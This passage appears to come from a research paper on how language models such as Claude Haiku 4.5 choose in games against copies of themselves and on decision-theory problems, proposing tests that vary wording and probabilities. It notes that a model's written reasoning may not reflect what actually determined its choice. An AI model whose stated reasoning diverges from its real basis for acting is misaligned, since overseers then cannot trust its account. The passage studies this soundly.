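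A model's written reasoning can help show how it chose, but the model may write down an argument that did not determine its choice. Its response to small changes in the prompt is further evidence. When the researchers named the test behind the similarity score, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from defecting at high scores to cooperating most of the time. The same change occurred when the score came from coin tosses, which give no information about the other player's strategy. This makes it harder to explain the change as a fixed procedure responding to new beliefs about the other player.

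The value-based learners that Bell and colleagues studied would learn to defect against copies that randomise separately, but six of the nine language models cooperate with a sufficiently similar player. Their cooperation may come from human writing about such problems or from reasoning when they choose. If so, further training on games against copies could weaken it, so developers would need to repeat the tests after each round.

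A better test of the procedure would use problems on which the theories disagree, such as evidential blackmail, where updateful EDT pays and FDT refuses. It would word each problem in unfamiliar ways, add irrelevant details, and vary the probabilities around the threshold at which each theory's recommendation changes. A model that always switched its choice at one theory's threshold would be behaving as that theory predicts, even if nothing inside the model resembled the theory's formula.
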